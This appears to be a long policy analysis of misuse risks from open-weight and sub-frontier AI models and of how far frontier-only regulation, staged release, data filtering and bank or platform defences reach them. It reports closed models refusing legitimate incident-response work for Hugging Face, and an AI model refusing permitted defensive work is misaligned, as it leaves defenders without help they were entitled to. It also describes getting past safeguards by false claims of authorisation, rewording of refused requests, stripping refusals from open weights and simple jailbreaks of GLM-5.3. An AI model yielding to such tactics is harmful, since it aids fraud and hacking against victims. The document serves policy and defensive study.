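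The number of people with access to a model matters more for lone attacks than for coordinated campaigns. Doubling the number of would-be lone attackers might double the damage they do. A campaign needs only one operator, and its size depends on how many agents that operator can afford to run. For campaigns, it could matter more whether a single competent fraudster or intelligence service gets a model that nobody can switch off than how many people have one.

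Losing the company's supervision also affects lone attackers and coordinated campaigns differently. A lone attacker may ask a chatbot a few dozen questions, which are easy to miss among the messages of a billion users but may be the only warning anyone could have had. A campaign run through a closed model is easier to spot because thousands of similar conversations come from a few accounts. If the operator switches to an open-weight model on his own hardware, the company can no longer see that pattern, though banks, platforms and victims may still notice the results.

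Refusals also hinder a campaign run by agents more than they hinder a person at a keyboard, who can reword the question and try again. Agents working unattended may stop. Suppose a job involves five openly harmful requests, and a model refuses each of them 57 per cent of the time, the average in the July benchmark. If the refusals were independent, the agents would get through all five only about 1.5 per cent of the time. They would do so 56 per cent of the time with the stripped model that complied with 89 per cent of requests, and every time with the other stripped model. The gap would be narrower in a real campaign, because many of the steps look innocent and a good harness can reword a request automatically.

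## What frontier-only safety measures reach and what they miss

Premise 4, that frontier-only measures do not reach sub-frontier models, depends on how lawmakers define the frontier. Their definitions use criteria such as the computing power spent on training a model, its developer's revenue or its score in a classified test, and some include models well behind the best. A near-frontier model from Beijing, a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a laptop, and last year's Claude are all sub-frontier, but the rules treat them differently.

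### What triggers each measure

A frontier-only measure applies only when a model or its developer meets a condition, called a trigger. The European Union's AI Act uses training computation as a trigger and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk if it judges the model equally capable.

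Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. A model with 30 billion parameters would therefore cross the EU's compute threshold only after about 56 trillion tokens. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would cross it after about 16 trillion. Moonshot AI trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, so Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold.

Below the line, a developer who publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence can skip the technical documentation that other developers must give regulators and business users, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above the line, the developer loses this exemption and must also test the model for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not the weights are public. Under the Act as adopted, these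 duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. All developers covered by the law must report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million (according to the bill tracker BillTrack50) must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Kimi K3 is probably not a frontier model under Californian law, because it would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

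New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It originally applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final version adopts California's definition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that revenue replaced computing power as the test of a large developer. The governor signed these changes in March 2026.

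President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead selects models by their assessed capability. It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order describes this access as voluntary and rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

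Companies also restrict access to their own closed models. They can do this because they run the models themselves, and the controls don't depend on any law. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as two versions of the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

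Governments can use this control too. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which did not return until 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein also criticised the government for acting without a standard. He noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, but with protection against arbitrary decisions. The order still took both models offline, which no order could do to every copy of Kimi K3.

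### The American exemption for open-weight models

The June order does not mention open-weight models. Any exemption is in the framework that officials wrote to carry out the order. The White House showed this framework to technology companies in August but did not publish it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said that the vetting would not apply to open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that, according to the framework, nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026), summarising American reports, adds that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

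The exemption is therefore probably real, but the reports support two slightly different versions of it. A promise not to restrict open models after release would still allow testing beforehand, whereas an exemption from vetting would not. Outsiders cannot check the framework's wording. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found the framework still unpublished on 10 September, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

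The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption. It argues that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, so treating them identically would "create paperwork without producing equal protection". This is a fair point about supervision after release, when the developer of an open-weight model has little left to supervise, but a weaker argument against testing before release, which matters more for a model that nobody can recall.

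The exemption also affects competition. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". If so, closed developers have a burden that open ones avoid. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that this could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration fears a few closed companies dominating AI more than it fears Chinese competition.

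American officials do test some open-weight models by other means. CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot AI released the weights, but had no power to delay the release.

### Three models under four triggers

The next table shows how the triggers apply to three sub-frontier models. The closed example is Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and has since surpassed.

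| Trigger | Kimi K3, Chinese and open-weight | Stripped small model on a home computer | Claude Opus 4.5, closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁵ training operations (EU) | Probably met, with no exemption for open weights | Not met by most small models | Almost certainly met |
| Over 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue (California, and New York from January) | Probably not met | Not met | Revenue met, operations undisclosed |
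| Advanced hacking ability in a classified test (US order) | Reportedly exempt | Not met | Too late, since Anthropic has already released it |
| Control of access | Only where a company hosts the model | None | Yes, for as long as Anthropic offers it |

Premise 4 is true of the stripped small model, which none of the measures reaches. It is only partly true of Kimi K3, because the EU's rules probably apply to its developer. It is not true of Opus 4.5, because Anthropic can monitor the model's use, ban users or withdraw it.

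But a measure can reach a model without preventing its misuse. Uren describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to attack at least 14 companies. OALABS Research, which obtained his working files, found that he often gave only vague instructions and let Claude supply the technical detail. He told the models he had permission to test the targets' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got the help he wanted by rewording the request. The developers controlled access to the models but could not tell a criminal from a legitimate tester.

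### Four reasons for a miss

The simplest reason frontier-only measures miss a model is that it does not meet their criteria. All the models in Puri's simulated campaigns fall below the EU's threshold and run on chips that American export controls do not restrict.

The developer may also be outside the jurisdiction. The AI Act covers foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and New York's law covers frontier models operating in the state, so being Chinese does not exempt Moonshot AI from either. But collecting a fine is much harder when a company has no local office or assets. An unnamed source told Axios that the American framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that." China's own draft export controls might reach Chinese developers that American rules cannot.

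The government's early access under the American order ends by the time the public can use the model. The EU's duties last longer, but Moonshot AI cannot monitor or correct a copy on somebody else's server. Whoever modifies that copy usually avoids these duties too, because under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, they generally become responsible for the model as a new provider only if the modification took more than a third of the computation used in the original training. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

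Finally, a measure may not cover the type of harm in question. The American test covers only hacking. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. These crimes include theft by deception, so a large enough automated fraud could qualify. But a campaign that took $2,000 from each of 100,000 people would steal $200 million, a fifth of the damage threshold, even if a court counted it as one incident.

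The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to covering coordinated harm. Developers who sign it agree to assess the risks of weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which includes attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations.

Removing one of these obstacles leaves the others in place. Even if Washington extended its framework to open-weight models, Moonshot AI could decline to take part, existing copies of Kimi K3 would stay in circulation, and the classified test would still not measure how well the model runs a scam.

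The June order's testing framework covers only frontier models, but other parts of the order apply whatever model is used. The order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, under laws that include those on identity fraud and wire fraud. It also directs agencies to strengthen the government's own systems. These measures apply as much to a hacker whose model runs on a laptop with its safeguards removed as to one using Claude, although prosecution depends on the police finding the hacker.

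### Why not lower the thresholds?

Puri argues against lowering the thresholds to cover small models. He estimated the computing needed for five common jobs and concluded that each needs more than any of his campaigns, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the jobs.

His assumptions do not fully support that conclusion. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The smallest version of his Brexit botnet takes about 10¹⁶ operations to generate 50,000 posts of 50 tokens with a 2-billion-parameter model. The largest takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ to generate 100,000 posts of 100 tokens with a 30-billion-parameter model.

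| Job | Operations |
|---|---|
| Eight hours of transcription at a 20-seat call centre | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Screening a day's email for 1,000 employees | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| **Writing the Brexit botnet's posts** | **10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷** |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structure of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Training a recommendation engine once | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

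Only the recommendation engine clearly needs more computing than the botnet. Driving and protein prediction overlap with the botnet's range, and the other two jobs need less. Puri puts the email job at 800,000 tokens, but a thousand employees who each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens get 10 million. Correcting this raises the job to about 10¹⁶ operations, the bottom of the botnet's range.

Puri's introduction more accurately describes the two kinds of work as overlapping, and an overlap is enough for his argument. A limit of 10¹⁶ operations would stop the botnet, but it would also stop a self-driving car's object recognition after about four hours. At the top of its range, the protein study uses as much computing as a 2-billion-parameter model needs to write about 2.5 million posts of 100 tokens each.

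This comparison is about limits on running models, such as chip controls. The EU and California count the operations used in training, so lowering their thresholds raises different problems. A threshold of 10²³ operations would cover any 30-billion-parameter model trained on more than about 0.6 trillion tokens, which is very little by current standards. It would bring in many start-ups and some universities, but the duties would still fall on the developer, not the person who downloaded the model. Regulators would also have to keep lowering the threshold, because small models keep improving. Lowering the revenue threshold would not reach a hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards and uploads it for free.

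### The case for concentrating on the frontier

Frontier-only measures can be worth having even if they miss a good deal of harm. New dangers usually appear first in the most capable models, so testing those models gives warning of what open-weight models may do next. GPT-6 Astra, for example, completed an attack on AISI's hardest simulated network, which the best open-weight model could not do. But frontier testing gives no warning of harms that nobody tests for, and it comes too late for much of the work in fraud and propaganda, which small models can already do.

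Supervising a few companies is also more practical than supervising everyone who has a model. Xinhua names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the developers most likely to have to submit models for testing. Officials can keep track of three companies more easily than the users of the more than 6,500 models tagged as stripped that Hugging Face alone hosted. The RAISE Act text published by the New York State Senate contains a modest version of this argument, that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". An operator can still switch to an open-weight model, but supervision of frontier developers may leave him with a worse one, as it did in the BOSSAI case.

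Frontier controls give defenders time, which is valuable if they use it. The June order creates a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These measures should work fairly well against coordinated hacking, because an attack through a known flaw fails once somebody has repaired it. They would do less against fraud. Banks can use the time to improve payment checks, but there is no equivalent of a software update for the people fraudsters deceive.

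The strongest argument for frontier measures is that the worst single acts require the most ability. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that somebody uses a frontier model to start an epidemic costing $10 trillion. The expected cost is $10 billion a year, so controls that halved the chance would be worth $5 billion a year. That is more than the $2.9 billion in losses that the FBI attributed to business email fraud in 2023. The epidemic figures are invented, and email fraud is only one kind of coordinated harm. Still, someone could accept all four premises and put the frontier first, because frontier measures may be worth having even if they don't reduce coordinated harm.

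Frontier controls might also slow progress in the open-weight models behind the frontier, if closed developers could stop other companies from training on their models' outputs. Axios reports that American officials have become more vocal about Chinese companies doing this with American models. The size of the effect is unclear, because Chinese laboratories also do a great deal of their own research.

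*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that concentrating on the frontier draws attention to closed models and away from human skill, harnesses and access to infrastructure. Recorded hacking campaigns partly support this. Attackers used the harness ARTEX with both Claude and DeepSeek, and an experienced hacker got much further than BOSSAI's operator did. A government that tested only models would learn little about harnesses or human skill.

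### Do safety researchers neglect open models?

Some critics think AI researchers, like regulators, overlook open models. A February 2026 post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, complains that leading figures in AI leave these models out of their forecasts. Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology" discusses the dangers of the next few years in nearly 20,000 words without mentioning open models. The post makes a similar complaint about *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues.

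According to the post, the omission matters because most of Amodei's defences assume that dangerous people do not have the weights. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles, uses a separate program to block answers about biological weapons, and can refuse access to anyone who breaks its rules. These measures do not restrain someone who runs an open model themselves.

The post reports several researchers' replies to this concern. The most common was that closed models will be so far ahead when it matters most that their owners can neutralise any threat from open ones. Kokotajlo gave a detailed version of this reply, though he said he was not confident of it. He thought that in 2028 a minor laboratory might release an open equivalent of the model his scenario places in February 2027. He expected that an "army of superintelligences" would by then be at work in the economy and the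 military. It would probably discover a terrorist group building a biological weapon, and would know how to limit the damage if it didn't.

The post objects that this would require monitoring people who use open models all over the world, starting within about two years. No country could do this alone, and Amodei himself regards mass surveillance as a grave danger. The author also thinks the timing is wrong, because models already give some help with biological weapons and the superintelligent defenders do not yet exist. The author still does not support regulating open models today and wants people to look for alternatives while there is time.

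Kokotajlo's argument is easier to accept if open models are far behind. In his example, they trail by nearly a year or more, whereas AISI's July study found a lag of four to seven months in hacking. The argument also concerns a catastrophe that governments would try very hard to prevent. They might not try as hard to stop thousands of small thefts, although banks might if the defensive systems became cheap enough.

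Researchers may also leave open models out because many safety techniques work only if the developer wants to use them. A method for keeping a company's agents under control is no help against a fraudster who wants his agents to deceive people. Someone who works on such methods can reasonably leave open models to others, as long as others do study them.

By late 2026, AISI was tracking open-weight models' hacking ability, OpenAI had tested how dangerous its own open-weight model could become, and Tech Against Terrorism's July benchmark had tested whether 23 open-weight models were willing to help terrorists. The charge of neglect now looks too strong for hacking and terrorism but still fair for fraud and propaganda, where nobody has measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier. The February post does little to fill that gap because it mainly covers biological weapons, loss of control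 and authoritarian surveillance.

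## Ways to limit harm from models below the frontier

Governments and companies can act before a developer publishes a model's weights, while hosting companies distribute them, or afterwards, at the banks, platforms and software makers that a campaign has to get past. Restricting a release can keep an ability from operators altogether, but only if they can't already download another model that has it. Small open-weight models can probably already handle the conversations that fraud and harassment require, so the later measures matter more for those harms.

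### Testing a model as a misuser would

Testing an open-weight model's refusals shows little about its risk, because users can remove them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore treat worst-case testing as a necessary step before release in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work for Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. In a worst-case test, testers remove the refusals, train the model further in a dangerous subject and compare its abilities with what people can already get, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*.

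Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a milder test by the American company that made Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models. Its researchers trained versions that complied with harmful requests and found that these gave no more help with hacking or weapons of mass destruction than existing open-weight models did. The test shows what the models can do when they no longer refuse, but not how much more they could do with further training in hacking or biology.

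Neither company's worst-case test covered fraud or propaganda. A test for coordinated harm would have to measure cost as well as ability. Testers could give the model a harness and a script, have it run a scam on simulated victims, and count the successes per $100. If a new model writes no better than the last one but costs half as much to run, an operator gets twice as many successes for the same money. A test of ability alone would not detect the change.

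Testing has little effect on legitimate users beyond a delay, though a university or start-up may struggle to pay for it. It protects people only if someone withholds a dangerous model, and the government institutes that tested Kimi K3 had no power to do that.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can widen access gradually. Thinking Machines suggests letting defenders use the model first, so they can find and fix weaknesses. Vetted organisations could then train it for defensive work, and safety researchers could examine its internals. The public would then get monitored access and, if the evidence by then supported it, the weights. The developer can withdraw access at any point before it releases the weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* raises the possibility that only verified users will ever get some models' weights. Any of those users could leak the file,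 so the restriction would weaken as more people received it.

Early access to a model can help defenders a great deal. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations with early access to Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights until 28 August because, it said, the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. By the developer's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests turning known flaws into working attacks, against 24.4 for GLM-5.2 (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that trusted partners got the model first and that Z.ai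 launched a service that uses it to scan code for flaws. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

Two weeks is a short time to repair software. Suppose organisations take 60 days on average to install a repair, and those that haven't installed it have the same chance of doing so each day. Only about a fifth would have installed it within two weeks, even if Z.ai's partners had found every flaw on the first day.

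The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards either. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. The result matters mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosted service or lack the skill to modify it, since a skilled operator with the weights could remove even strong refusals.

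Staged release is most useful against hacking, where defenders can fix the vulnerabilities they find. It would do less against fraud, although a period of monitored access might show how fraudsters use a new model while the company can still ban them. Most legitimate users would only have to wait, whereas permanently restricting access to verified users would be harder on hobbyists and on researchers without an institution to vouch for them.

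### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material by filtering its training data. The best evidence comes from biology, where Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous topics. One filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. According to Tse and colleagues, filtered models resist later retraining far better than models whose developers try to remove the knowledge after training. But a filter applied to gpt-oss was ineffective, and a user can still give a filtered model the missing documents or let it search for them.

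Filtering training data may work well for biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific laboratory findings. Thinking Machines argues that a model learns these findings from particular documents rather than working them out by general reasoning, so a model trained without those documents would lack the knowledge.

Filtering training data is a poor defence against most fraud and propaganda, because models learn to persuade from ordinary text. A model learns how to win a stranger's trust from novels, sales letters, advice columns and millions of friendly messages, and it uses the same skill to write a charity appeal. Removing all that material would produce a model that nobody wanted. Bengio and colleagues noted in a November 2025 update to their report that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive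 text.

Hacking falls somewhere in between, because it requires both some specialised knowledge and the understanding of how programs work and fail that every good programmer needs. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two.

Moonshot AI removed security-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general programming. The released model still performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. This result doesn't show whether the removal lowered the model's performance, because AISI tested only the released version. A version trained on the full data might have done much better than Mythos 5, or no better than the released one.

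*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot AI's own comparison of the two versions, which tested whether they could turn recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel into working attacks. The released model solved 81.0 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and a version trained without the removal solved 90.5 per cent. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, an operator could make up the difference with one or two extra attempts per target. Extra attempts would not help with any tasks that the removal put beyond the model's ability, and the averages don't show whether there were any.

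The gap on Moonshot AI's test cannot be added to AISI's result, because AISI measured attacks on whole networks and did not test whether the model could write new exploits. The removal also came late. Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with further training, so the new model presumably kept much of what Kimi K3 had learned about hacking. Filtering the data from the start, as in the biology studies, might have had a larger effect.

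Reuters reported in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) that Moonshot aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit rises whenever closed models improve, so it would eventually permit the release of almost any hacking ability, whether or not defenders have had time to prepare. Removing data to curb hacking ability also hurts defenders, since a company checking its own old software gets a weaker tool.

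### Hosting sites and export controls

Once a developer has published the weights, most people get them from a repository such as Hugging Face or use the model through a company that runs it for them. Tse and colleagues think these intermediaries must largely take over checking customers' identities and monitoring use. A repository could remove models advertised for crime, or require identification to download the most capable models. A company that runs models for others could do nearly everything a developer of closed models does, including banning users.

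Duties on these companies would work best for large models. Cornelißen reports that GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, so many of its users will rent access to it. Such duties might have stopped the operator in Zhuhai who attacked through DeepSeek's own service, but they would not have stopped BOSSAI's operator, who ran stripped models on his own hardware, or a fraudster with a small model on a laptop. Operators could also move to a company in a more permissive country.

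Repositories have trouble enforcing conditions on modified models, because the original restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads an altered version. Licence terms are hard to enforce in any case. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it. Monitoring by hosts would also take some privacy away from people who can't afford to run a model themselves, and privacy is one reason people choose open-weight models.

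China's draft export controls of October 2026 could affect what reaches foreign repositories. Reuters reports that they would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for public comment later that month. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports.

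Because of the exemption, the controls would not affect models already in circulation, and they would not stop a hacker in China from using a Chinese model. Their effect on future open-weight releases will depend on how readily officials grant the simplified licences. Strict licensing would also hurt foreign companies that rely on Chinese models for ordinary work.

### Measures that work whatever the model

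Besides a model, a campaign needs accounts, targets, and often somewhere to receive money. Defenders can make these harder to get even if they don't know which model the operator uses.

| Measure | What the operator has less of | Main harms it reaches | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account verification | Believable accounts | Fake support, harassment, marketplace fraud | Lost anonymity, and exclusion of people without documents |
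| Fraud checks at banks | Accounts that can receive stolen money | Fraud | Delayed or blocked payments |
| Faster software repairs | Vulnerable systems | Hacking through known flaws | Interruptions and occasional faulty updates |
| Detection of coordinated accounts | Time before removal | Fake support, harassment | Wrongful suspensions |

A more persuasive model may not help a fraudster who has too few bank accounts to collect the payments. Suppose he holds 100,000 conversations and one person in 200 agrees to pay, which makes 500 possible payments. He controls 20 bank accounts, and banks freeze each one after ten suspicious payments, so he can collect only 200. A model that persuades twice as many people would not increase that number. If banks learn to freeze the accounts after five payments, he collects 100, whether he uses a model that runs on a laptop or the best one available. The number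 of payments he collects is the smaller of n × p and b × m, where n is the number of conversations, p the share that succeed, b the number of bank accounts and m the payments each can receive.

A scammer might ask for gift cards or cryptocurrency instead of a bank transfer, so banks cannot solve the problem alone. If a bank held every large first payment to a stranger for a day, some victims would have time to reconsider, but honest customers would also face delays, for example when paying a builder.

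Verification works by raising the price of an account. In a hypothetical case, if a phone or identity check raised the price of a fake account from 10 cents to $5, 10,000 accounts would cost an operator $50,000 instead of $1,000. An increase of that kind would deter many fraudsters but few governments. Political dissidents may have good reason to refuse an identity check, so a platform might verify only the accounts that sell goods, buy advertising or message large numbers of strangers.

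Faster repairs protect against any attacker who relies on known flaws. Suppose 10,000 organisations run a faulty program, and each day attackers break into one in a thousand of those that haven't repaired it. If a repair takes 60 days on average, attackers eventually break into about 570 organisations. If it takes 20 days, they break into about 200. But if AI also lets attackers work three times as fast, the total returns to about 570, so defenders must speed up as much as attackers to keep their losses steady.

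A platform could look for fake supporters by checking for signs that AI wrote their posts or that their accounts work together. Tse and colleagues point out that anyone running an open-weight model privately can leave out or remove the hidden marks that identify AI-generated text. Coordination is harder to hide because the accounts must support one another to create a false consensus, as the campaigners did in the experiment by Orlando and colleagues. A more careful swarm could vary its behaviour, but that would probably make it less effective.

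Mistakes are a serious problem at this scale. If a platform has 10 million accounts, 10,000 of them fake, a detector that catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of real users would flag 9,000 fake accounts and 99,900 real ones. The platform would do better to investigate groups of linked accounts before suspending anybody. Even then, it could mistake a real protest movement for a fake one, because real movements also coordinate.

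### Open models in defence

Restricting open-weight models can also hurt the people defending against attacks. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, closed models refused the work, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Records of an attack contain the attacker's commands and tools, so a request to explain them can look much like a request for help with an attack. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can also keep any stolen passwords in those records private.

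This is good evidence that open-weight models can help in an emergency, when nobody has time to apply for special access. It is weaker evidence that defenders will always need them, because closed developers could approve security teams in advance. The 10,000 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview show what defenders can do with a closed model that does not refuse their requests. But a developer can approve only the organisations it knows about, and a government can cut off foreign users, as the US did with Mythos in June.

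Small organisations may benefit less from either kind of model. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that the danger of an open model at Mythos's level depends on the harness and computing power it needs as well as the weights. The same requirements limit defenders. A rural hospital could download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free but lack the hardware to run it and the staff to fix any flaws it found. One well-equipped group of attackers could search thousands of hospitals' systems for flaws, while each hospital has to fix its own systems or pay someone who can.

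### Alexander's argument for waiting

In August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued against trying to ban open-weight models now. He is neutral about them and doubts that they can last, but in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* he gives several reasons for letting events settle the matter:

1. The public resists paying to prepare for a disaster but reacts strongly once one begins. People should therefore spend their political influence on prevention only where the first limited disaster would come too late.
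2. A takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.
3. Hacking with open-weight models is not. Criminals would do billions of dollars of damage, and the government would ban the models long before the internet collapsed.
4. Bioterrorism is more frightening, but AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An attack that killed two people instead of one would be enough to prompt a ban.
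5. More than a hundred companies have publicly supported open-weight models, so a campaign against them would probably fail and use up influence needed elsewhere.

He also thinks open-weight models may be worth having, because they would let people own their AI instead of depending on a few companies, and because defenders might still learn to cope with the risks.

The argument requires harm to arrive gradually. This is plausible for hacking, since attackers with better models will probably start with the easiest targets, as BOSSAI did. It is less certain for bioterrorism. Alexander himself says the main difficulty is that attempts are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no attempts between the mild stage and the catastrophic one. If somebody makes a serious attempt every two years on average and the mild stage lasts a year, the chance of no attempt, and therefore no warning,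 is 61 per cent. Alexander replies that better AI would also make attempts more frequent. If it quadrupled them, the chance of no warning would fall to 14 per cent, which is still a large risk when the result could be an epidemic.

People must also notice the harm and trace it to an open-weight model. Alexander cites the Hugging Face break-in as an incident that changed public attitudes, but the company that owned the agents identified them and published a report. An operator with a stripped model would do neither. Acronis could describe BOSSAI's models because the operator had left his server open. Fraud is even less likely to alarm the public, because thousands of victims each lose a modest sum and cannot tell which model wrote the messages.

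Alexander could answer, perhaps rightly, that hacking alone will attract enough attention. But a government alarmed by hacking would most naturally restrict models that are good at hacking, and might leave alone the small models used for scams.

A ban must also come while it can still help. It could not recall models already in circulation, but it could stop the release of better ones while defenders fixed the flaws that existing models can be used to exploit. This would help a good deal against hacking but much less against fraud and harassment, for which existing models are probably already capable enough.

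### Acting before release

The strongest reason to act early is that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, warns that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. It proposes tiered conditions, with the strictest for the most capable models.

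One developer's caution achieves little when competitors publish similar models, so acting early would probably require common rules. Governments that compete over AI, especially the United States and China, would have to agree on them. A shared minimum delay before publication, to give defenders time to prepare, might be easier to agree on than a permanent ban because every developer could still publish eventually.

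Someone can expect open release to cause many deaths and still not oppose it. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that openly releasing models able to help amateurs significantly would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. This figure is a personal judgement about a future level of ability. The paper nevertheless treats AI takeover as a greater concern, and suggests that open-weight models could reduce that larger risk by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of the danger. Anyone who thinks a takeover is unlikely would give those benefits less weight and have more reason to restrict release.

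The answer to this dispute therefore depends on the harm. Acting before release makes most sense for biological weapons, where the first warning might be an epidemic. For hacking, delaying release long enough to fix vulnerable software has much smaller drawbacks than a ban and doesn't need a disaster to win support. For fraud, propaganda and harassment, there is little left to withhold, but banks and platforms can improve their defences without waiting for a disaster or settling the argument about open weights.

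### The November framework

Tse and colleagues propose a procedure for acting early that sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish a green model's weights in full, provided the risk is acceptable even after someone removes the model's safeguards. They should restrict or stage the release of a yellow model and suspend the release of a red one.

To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do at its most dangerous, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model is too dangerous when the first three together exceed what society can withstand. The same model could therefore be too dangerous in June and acceptable in December, if defenders had repaired enough software by then. Tse and colleagues also recognise that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with everybody else, and they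 ask developers to review the cumulative effect of successive releases. Both points improve on judging each model only as its developer ships it.

The test is hard to apply. The framework does not quantify how much harm a society can absorb, and the developer makes that judgement despite wanting to release the model. A release that well-defended banks in one country can handle may overwhelm banks in another, but the developer publishes the same file in both countries.

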